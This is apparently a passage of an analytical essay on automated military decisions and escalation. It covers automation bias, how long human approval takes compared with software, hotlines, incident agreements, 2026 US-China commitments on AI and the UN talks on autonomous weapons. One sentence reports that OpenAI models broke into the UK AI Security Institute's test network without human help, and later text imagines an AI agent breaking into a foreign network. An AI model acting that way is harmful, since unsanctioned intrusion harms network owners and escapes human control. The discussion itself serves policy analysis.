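Even with a good link and enough time, people tend to trust machine advice too much. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick on a monitoring task. People without an automated aid did better than people with a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz attributes the friendly fire by American Patriot missile crews in 2003 to the same kind of misplaced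 trust.

Safety can depend heavily on how many of the software's errors a human reviewer catches. Suppose the software wrongly requests permission to fire in one alert out of 100. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of these errors lets through one wrong shot per 1,000 alerts, while a reviewer who catches two in ten lets through eight. The armed forces could measure how many errors reviewers catch by including false requests in exercises and counting the rejections.

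The best-known case of a person overruling a machine is from 1983, when a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust a more sophisticated system. He adds that time pressure makes people rely on quick judgements, but thinks faster detection could give leaders more time to think. Much would depend on whether commanders used the extra minutes to check the warning or to strike sooner.

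### Where a human decision costs the most time

Automating a decision speeds up a conflict only if the decision was the slow step. The next table compares a ten-minute human decision with a one-second software decision, using rough figures for how long each act takes to reach its target.

| Response | Time to reach the target | Total with a person | Total with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile fired from 1,000 km away | 67 minutes | 77 minutes | 67 minutes |
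| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 30 minutes | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Cyberattack prepared in advance | 5 seconds | 10 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Jamming a nearby drone | Almost none | 10 minutes | 1 second |

Removing the person makes the cruise missile exchange about 13 per cent faster and the cyber exchange about 100 times faster. Flash wars are therefore much more plausible in cyberspace, or between drones at close range, than between missile forces far apart. Unfortunately, these are also the cases in which a human decision slows the exchange most. A government that has an hour before a missile arrives loses relatively little by taking ten minutes to decide how to respond.

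Cyberattacks could reasonably be left out of this group, because an attacker usually has to find a way into a network first, which may take weeks. An automated defence can therefore strike back quickly only at systems its owner has already broken into. This makes an endless cyber exchange less likely, because each side would run out of prepared attacks. This limit may be weakening, though, because OpenAI models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's test network without human help.

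Requiring human approval slows a state's defence less if the rule covers only acts outside its own networks. Software could still block an intruder, disconnect a computer or change passwords at full speed, and none of this gives the other side anything to retaliate against. A person would have to approve any attack on a foreign system. In Velez-Green's scenario, this rule would break the loop at the first automatic strike, even if only one of the two countries adopted it. That country would be unable to shut down an attacker's server immediately, which could matter during a serious attack.

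### Hotlines and rules of behaviour

Some limits work only if both sides take part. A hotline, for example, lets one government tell another that an act was a mistake before the other responds. It can't interrupt an exchange that takes seconds, but it may prevent the next one. It also depends on the other government answering. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

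Even when somebody answers, the caller may be lying, since a state that attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident. The other side would have more reason to believe the explanation if the caller also gave something up, such as by withdrawing the drones involved or sharing their records.

Rules of behaviour are easier to check. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their warships. It prohibited mock attacks, in which one ship aimed its weapons at another, and the two navies met every year to review incidents. The voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which the American and Chinese navies accepted in 2014, advises ships not to point fire-control radars at each other. If two patrol drones followed that advice, neither would lock on, and the escalation in the earlier example would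 stop at jamming. Neither state would need to inspect the other's software, because an aircraft's receivers can detect a radar lock.

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model. States would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and notify each other about accidents. He thinks this is particularly useful for software, because it is hard to show a rival that a software action was accidental. The agreement could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. He expects it to work best in peacetime and to have only a modest effect, since he believes the original agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

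Verification is difficult mainly because nobody can see how autonomous a system is. A drone could show a light or broadcast a code to signal that software was in control, and a rival might then be readier to treat a sudden swerve as a fault. But a state could also mark a remotely piloted drone as autonomous and blame a deliberate attack on its software. Even honest markings have a drawback, because a rival can use them to identify which aircraft will respond predictably to a provocation.

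States might also refuse because sharing information could reveal what their systems can do, or help a rival make its own more reliable. Horowitz suggests beginning with methods that improve safety without improving performance, like the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. He admits it isn't clear how this would work for AI.

### What governments have agreed so far

Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Its recommended measures include being able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. This might stop a faulty drone, but it is less likely to stop two drones that are both following their rules, because neither would appear to be malfunctioning. The declaration isn't legally binding and has no inspectors, so each country judges its own compliance. That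 makes it easy to endorse, though some governments may not want to accept standards that a rival drafted.

The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. If both countries comply, a program can't launch a nuclear weapon on its own, but it can still give a president a false warning. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance. The states most tempted to automate are those that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike, and Horowitz expects them to be less willing to sign such agreements.

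On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The proposal did not cover export controls on computer chips, on which the two governments disagree. Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and further talks in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

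This channel could help after an incident such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network, when the victim needs to know whether a government ordered it. Either country can check that the line works by using it, but it would have to judge for itself whether the answers were true. The announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not define what counts as an incident. A government may also stay silent to avoid admitting a weakness, or because the incident involved a secret operation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular reports of minor incidents would be one way to build that habit.

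After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that military decisions using AI should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than the nuclear agreement, and in principle it could cover a patrol drone's decision to fire. But neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). "Involve" is also a weak word, since people were involved at every stage when the American military nearly boarded the Chinese ship by mistake. A stricter rule would name the acts that need approval and the rank of the person who must give it. Each side would then have to trust that the other wasn't leaving those acts to software to react faster.

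### The United Nations talks

The widest negotiations are about a treaty on autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. By the midpoint of the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 countries supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

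Early on 21 November, the conference ended with a much weaker result. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for such a treaty, describes how the text was weakened. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol became a proposal to negotiate an "instrument" of unspecified legal status. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three in the morning, both had been removed, and the countries agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

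Russia did the most to block the talks, but other countries also opposed binding rules. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that, according to EU diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Leading developers of these weapons want fewer restrictions on building them, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

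A strong treaty could require human control over attacks on both sides, but whether it prevented escalation would depend on its terms. If a person only had to choose an area and a type of target before launch, two compliant drones could still trigger attacks from each other in flight. A treaty on weapons might also leave out cyberattacks, where human decisions slow an exchange the most.

Verification would be difficult but perhaps not impossible. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armed forces record the human decision behind each attack and store a digital fingerprint of the record. After a disputed attack, inspectors could ask for the record and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. This would show that a person had approved the attack, but not that they had thought about it. A state might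 still refuse to hand over its records, because they could reveal how its weapons find their targets.

Løvold concludes that countries serious about legal rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would restrain its members, but the rivals most likely to deploy such systems against each other would probably not join.
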